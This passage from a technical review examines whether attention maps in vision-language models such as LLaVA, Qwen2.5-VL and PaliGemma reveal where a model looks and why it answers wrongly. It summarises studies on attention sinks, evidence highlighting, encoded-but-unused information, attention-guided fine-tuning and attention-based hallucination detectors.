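Sharpness is also the wrong standard for some questions. When LLaVA-1.5 was shown three baseball players, its map had three separate groups of bright patches. Counting the players requires this, but the group count scores it as less focused. (The model answered "Four", with a probability of 0.92.) About 22 percent of LLaVA's correct answers on POPE had scattered maps, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Mann and colleagues think such cases cancel out the cases where sharpness helps. Pooling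 different tasks can't be the whole explanation, though, since the shape measures were also at chance on POPE alone.

Attention sinks can also make an averaged map look sharp. PaliGemma wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Mann and colleagues describe its attention as sharply focused on the dog, with an entropy of 0.321. Weight spread evenly over fewer than two patches would have the same entropy, so the map could easily have missed the collar. The map may partly reflect a sink.

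Mann and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the heads that contributed most to the output. The best fit explained 8 percent of the variance in PaliGemma, a correlation of about 0.28, and under 1 percent in the other two models. They didn't select heads based on whether they follow the named object, as localization heads do.

They came closest to testing location when they inspected 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers on POPE. In about 15 percent, attention was concentrated in one tight spot on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to the chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" But they don't report how many correct answers had equally good maps, so we can't tell which row of the first table applies.

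Attention still seems to matter to the answers, since hiding the 30 percent of patches with the most attention lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma by 8 to 11 points. But the study did not test hiding random patches for comparison, and in the deletion test on V\*, even hiding random regions lowered the score by 6 points.

Results for single words also differ from those for whole answers. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that words for objects in the image have compact attention on the relevant patches, while words for invented objects have scattered attention. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer could hide this difference.

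### Wrong answers from the right region

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did take location into account, using questions for which people had marked the evidence in the image. It compared the attention on evidence patches with the attention on other patches. In the deeper layers, the evidence patches got more attention whether the answer was right or wrong, so attending to the evidence isn't enough for a right answer. However, the comparison uses averages, and some of the wrong answers may have come with little attention to the evidence. It also doesn't measure how much likelier a right answer becomes when attention to the evidence is high.

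Liu and colleagues then used the attention to help the model:

1. On about 100 annotated examples, they find the 10 percent of layers whose attention best separates evidence patches from the rest.
2. For a new question, they average the maps of those layers. They replace any patch that is more than ten times as bright as its brightest neighbor with the neighbors' average, which should remove isolated sinks, and smooth the result.
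3. They multiply each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the map's value at that pixel. Pixels with e = 1 keep their brightness, and pixels with e = 0 lose half of it.
4. They ask the question again with the new image.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for four models, averaged over four benchmarks that mostly require reading text in documents and photographs:

| | Original image | Prompt to look at the evidence | Evidence highlighted |
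|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 69.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.6 | 56.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 69.3 | 70.2 | 75.3 |

Highlighting removed between 11 and 21 percent of the errors, while telling the model to look at the evidence made almost no difference. The average gain across all eight models was 5.67 points. Because of a technical problem, four of these models, from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, received highlighting based on Qwen2.5-VL's attention. Their gains show that highlighting helps, but not that these models had attended to the evidence themselves.

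Even in the Qwen and Gemma models, the gain doesn't prove that the model had already extracted the answer. The darkened image passes through the encoder again, and with less clutter the model may extract information it missed the first time.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a spot-the-difference task. Its 3,000 pairs of photographs differ in an object's color, presence or position. In some failures, the attention maps showed almost nothing at the changed region, and the model seemed to guess. In others, the map highlighted the changed region, but the model described the wrong change there. The paper gives examples of both failures but no rate for either.

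Lv and colleagues also looked for the part of the layer where the errors arise. They compared consistent answers with answers in which a model contradicted itself by agreeing both that two images were the same and that they were different. The attention step of each layer changed the model's vectors about equally in the two groups. The feed-forward step, a small network that processes each token separately, changed them more in the contradictory answers. Mann and colleagues found that feed-forward steps accounted for 48 to 82 percent of the growth in the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. If much of an answer is formed in steps that involve no attention, a model can attend to the right region and still give a wrong answer.

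### Whether the model had the information

A model that attends to a red light and answers "green" may not have encoded that the light is red, or may have encoded the color but not used it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

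The VELens method turns each patch vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and scores the patch by the fraction of alternative answers ranked below the correct word. If a car is yellow and the alternatives are red, blue, green and white, a patch on the car that ranks only "white" above "yellow" scores 0.75. A classifier then uses the scores from the object's patches across all layers to determine whether the model encoded the color. A second classifier checks whether the model located the object.

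The classifiers found the necessary evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Since a classifier can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, n the share of errors in which the classifiers find nothing, and r the rate at which they find nothing when the evidence is truly missing. Errors with missing evidence contribute (1 − μ) × r to n, and n can't be smaller than that, so

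μ ≥ 1 − n / r

Because r cannot be observed directly, Veikherman and colleagues add noise to the object and measure how often the classifiers then find nothing. They assume that the classifiers would find nothing at least as often if the evidence were truly missing. For LLaVA, n is 0.156, and the published bound implies that r is about 0.69, so μ is at least 1 − 0.156 / 0.69, or about 0.77. The bound for Qwen is 0.61.

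These percentages can include errors made while looking at the wrong region. The color classifier gets the object's location from human annotations, but the model has to find the object itself, in scenes with more than 17 objects on average. If the model reads the color of the wrong car, the error still counts as encoded but unused.

In this study, attention weights were very good for locating objects but much worse for identifying their attributes. A classifier trained on the weights separated the object's region from the rest of the image with an AUROC of 1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen. Such classifiers scored between 0.67 and 0.83 at deciding whether an attribute belonged to the object, while VELens scored between 0.82 and 0.97. A map that peaks on the traffic light is good evidence that the model located the light, but weaker evidence that it detected the color.

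Veikherman and colleagues also increased the attention from every text token to the object's region, in every layer. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the classifiers had found the evidence and 12 percent of the others. More attention to the right region helped most when the classifiers had found the evidence, but even then, about three quarters of the errors remained.

### Training attention toward the right region

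Training can also push attention toward the right place. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, fine-tuned VLMs with a target map for each question. If the question is how often two lines cross, the target P marks the patches where they cross, with some smoothing. The model's map Q comes from the last answer token, averaged over heads and renormalized over the image. The training loss adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two maps, averaged over the L layers:

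loss = next-word loss + (1/L) Σ_l Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i^(l))

Suppose there are two crossings, each covering one patch, and the target puts 0.5 on each patch. If the model puts 0.1 on each, the layer adds log 5, or 1.61, to the sum. If the maps match, it adds nothing. Because of the renormalization, the extra term affects where in the image the attention goes, but doesn't directly affect the image's share of the total.

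LLaVA-1.5 counted the crossings correctly in 27.9 percent of the test images before fine-tuning, 49.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and just over 55 percent with the attention loss. The test set has only about 240 images, so the attention loss added roughly 15 correct answers. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the target maps, which mark where the crossings are.

The gain still fits the idea that looking at the right place helps, as does the small improvement Berger and colleagues got from rewarding attention to named objects. But better answers don't require good attention maps. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 to match phrases with regions taught it the task, even though its averaged attention became worse at matching them.

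### Attention to the model's own words

Some methods try to detect hallucinations from how much attention goes to each part of the input, rather than where in the image it goes. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a model may be guessing when it relies heavily on its own earlier words. When the model names an object in a caption, the Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention weights on all the words it has already written, by default using the first layer and averaging over heads. A higher score means the object is more likely to be invented.

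On captions from three 7-billion-parameter VLMs, the score separated invented objects from real ones with an average AUROC of 0.850. The best earlier method, which uses attention to the image in the middle layers, averaged 0.803 but outperformed the score on one of the three models. The score needs no training and no extra runs of the model.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested the attention to other parts of the input, on photographs from COCO:

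| Attention to | AUROC, first layer | AUROC, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier words | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| The instruction | 0.847 | 0.835 |
| The image | 0.821 | 0.787 |
| The start token | 0.835 | 0.681 |

In the first layer, attention to the instruction detected invented objects almost as well as attention to the model's own words, with the sign reversed. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out that the weights sum to 1, so the four shares are correlated. The word's position in the caption is probably another reason. If the first layer spread its attention evenly over 576 patches, 40 other input tokens and the earlier words, the earlier words would get 3 percent of the weight after 20 words and 14 percent after 100, and the shares of everything else would shrink. Because invented objects tend to come late in a caption, a score based only on position would also detect some of them.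 The main comparisons in *PAS* don't include position alone as a baseline.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, show how badly position can distort such comparisons. In captions of 5,000 COCO photographs by LLaVA-1.5, real objects got more attention to the image on average than invented ones. At most positions in the caption, however, invented objects got as much or more. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which a simplified case with invented numbers illustrates:

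| Attention to the image | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects (80 percent early) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Invented objects (20 percent early) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Invented objects get more attention at both positions, but most of them appear late, when attention to the image is low for every word. Repetition has a similar effect, because attention to the image is higher when a word first names an object, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

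Their own detector combines the attention of individual heads with the model's confidence, the word's position and the number of times the caption mentions the object. After they used it to filter invented objects out of LLaVA's captions, an average of 19.4 percent of the captions still contained one. That figure rose to 22.0 percent when they left out the head-level attention and to 36.1 percent when they left out position and repetition.

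The Los Alamos score has so far been tested mainly on captions, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave questions about images to future work. The laboratory's announcement (*Seeing Or Guessing?*, Los Alamos Daily Post, 2026) suggests that the score could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging and on engineering diagrams. Answers in these settings are often only a few words long, so there is very little earlier text for the score to measure.
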